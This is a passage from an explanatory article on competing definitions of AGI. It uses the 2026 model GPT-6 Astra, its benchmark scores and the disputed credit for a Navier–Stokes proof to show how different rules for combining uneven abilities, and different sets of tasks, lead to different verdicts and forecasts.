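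The range of tasks matters as much. Marcus's earlier list included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but he and Brundage left physical tasks out of the bet, partly so that it would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. The coffee test is a physical task, and Astra, which runs on a computer, would need a robot to attempt it. Anyone whose definition includes physical work therefore cannot reach a verdict on Astra alone.

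Definitions also differ in whether they judge what a system can do or how it learned to do it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn better than people from much less. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in few moves, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read, so it would not meet Bach's standard for AGI even if it did every job perfectly.

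Even on a single benchmark, whether Astra passes can depend on how reliable it is required to be. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives two scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four attempts. If the pass mark were 95 percent, it would pass only on the second figure. That figure is the relevant one for a user who can easily check which attempt worked. Otherwise the first is safer to use, and errors add up over a long job. If a job consisted of ten such tasks and the failures were independent, Astra would get all ten right at the first attempt only about 28 percent of the time (0.88¹⁰).

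The last choice is what counts as one system. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, settling one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an unreleased internal system rather than to Astra, though it was natural to connect the proof with Huang's post of two days earlier. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a blog post with the same title, a group of agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

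Together, OpenAI's models made a discovery that almost no person could make, but Astra's own contribution was difficult checking and formalizing. AGI Society rightly treats the proof as evidence about what OpenAI can build, but not about Astra. It can still consistently use results from earlier GPT models, because a new model usually keeps the abilities of its weaker predecessors but may lack those of a stronger model.

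Even the internal system's share of the credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model had not looked up user data, but did not say whether it had been trained on his and Alpöge's sessions. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute matters for definitions like the one in the bet, which requires discoveries made with little or no human involvement.

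### Adding up uneven abilities

Suppose people agreed on all of these choices and tested a system on five abilities, with 1 as the human level. It scores 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2. They could still disagree about whether it has reached human level overall, because there are several ways to combine the scores:

| Rule | Result | Human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | Yes |
| More than half of the abilities above 1 | 3 of 5 | Yes |
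| Average, counting no score as more than 1 | 82% | No, short of 100% |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | No |

The plain average is (1.4 + 1.3 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 5, which is 1. With the three high scores cut to 1, the total is 4.1 out of 5, or 82 percent. OpenAI's charter is closest to the second rule, since its standard is "most" work. *A Definition of AGI* resembles the third, because a model can get at most 10 points for mathematics, however skilled it is. DeepMind's researchers now set a system's level by its lowest ability.

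Which improvement helps most also depends on the rule. Raising the best score from 1.4 to 2.0 lifts the plain average to 1.12 and changes none of the other results. Raising the worst score from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts the plain average to only 1.08, but it lifts the capped average to 90 percent and triples the minimum. A company that wants to announce AGI based on the plain average can therefore concentrate on what its models already do well.

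Of the four, the plain average is the hardest to defend as a test of generality. It lets great strength in one ability make up for near-helplessness in another, and it assumes that scoring 0.4 above human level in mathematics, say, offsets scoring 0.4 below it in memory. The minimum suits a job that needs all five abilities and that nobody else can help with. If a person can take over the part that the system does badly, the number of strong abilities is a better guide to how useful the system will be. The capped average is a reasonable way to track progress toward a system with no gaps.

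### Whether AGI needs a single definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* relates the problem to the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, such as art, whose proper use people keep disputing because the word both describes and praises. The paper doesn't decide whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, but it predicts that more evidence about what systems can do won't end the argument by itself. It recommends that anyone who claims AGI has arrived should say which definition they are using, and that everyone else should ask who wrote that definition and who gains from it.

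The dispute about Astra partly confirms this prediction. Brockman, Marcus and Walsh all accepted ARC Prize's results and still disagreed about AGI. But they disagreed partly about facts, such as how Astra would do on open-ended work, which further tests could settle. The prediction would also matter less if a system met every serious definition, because people could then agree on the verdict while keeping their different definitions.

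Naming a definition is a good rule, and neither Brockman nor Huang followed it. The rule alone is not enough, because a company can look at its results and then choose a definition that fits them. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is less open to this, since they published the tasks three years before the deadline and left the decision to judges. It is also fair to ask who gains from a claim, as Nvidia sells the chips Astra was trained on, but having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false.

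A more radical response is that every definition of general intelligence depends on a chosen set of tasks, and the evidence for this is strong. Legg and Hutter tried to include every computable environment, but their rankings still depended on the choice of programming language. Chollet openly restricts his tests to tasks that people care about. Johnson makes the same point about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools.

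Some sets of tasks suit a given purpose better than others. A hospital may prefer tasks that show whether a system can read scans, while a government may prefer tasks that show which jobs are at risk. "Astra is AGI" leaves out which tasks the speaker has in mind, just as "this car is fast enough" leaves out the purpose. The claim that Astra learns new games in fewer moves than most people is less exciting, but it can be checked.

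The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a third view in an interview with TRT World. He said that when AGI was still far off, "these differences in definitions didn't matter much", but that more details of the terrain become visible as one nears the surface. This explains well why the argument is happening now. The chess computer Deep Blue failed every definition in the table above that can be used to judge a single system, so nobody needed to choose among them. Astra meets some, fails one and has not been tested on most.

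The vagueness of "AGI" did cause some harm in the past, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the term. Bostrom joked that AGI was whatever level of intelligence led OpenAI to cut its obligations to Microsoft. That problem has largely gone. According to Tech Trenches, Brockman said at the Astra briefing that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This may partly explain why he could announce the AGI era so casually.

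### Forecasts that depend on the wording

Forecasts of AGI vary by decades, and some of that variation comes from the definition:

| What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Language models handle open-ended requests | Already happened by 2023, according to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| AI does eight of the ten tasks in the bet | By the end of 2027, according to Brundage |
| A public model scores above 95 percent on *A Definition of AGI* | 50 percent likely by the end of 2028, according to Khoja |
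| Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047, the median in expert surveys |
| Machines fully automate human labor | Even odds only by 2116, in the same surveys |

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Those odds normally make sense only for someone at least 91 percent sure of winning, but here they are weaker evidence of confidence, because both men promised to donate their stakes whatever happened and the winner only chooses the charity.

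These forecasts come from different people, so most of the rows differ because of optimism as well as wording. The last two are more informative, because both come from expert surveys that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why automating labor would take another 69 years. Apparently people give much later dates when they think about whole jobs than about separate tasks. The surveys are older than the models of 2026, and their dates may be far too late, but newer models don't explain the gap between the two dates.

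A forecast without a fixed definition is also hard to score. Huang predicted in 2023 that software would pass tests of normal human intelligence within five years. He said AGI had been achieved in the spring of 2026, citing a hypothetical billion-dollar app, and again in September without a criterion, so the two announcements don't show whether his prediction came true.
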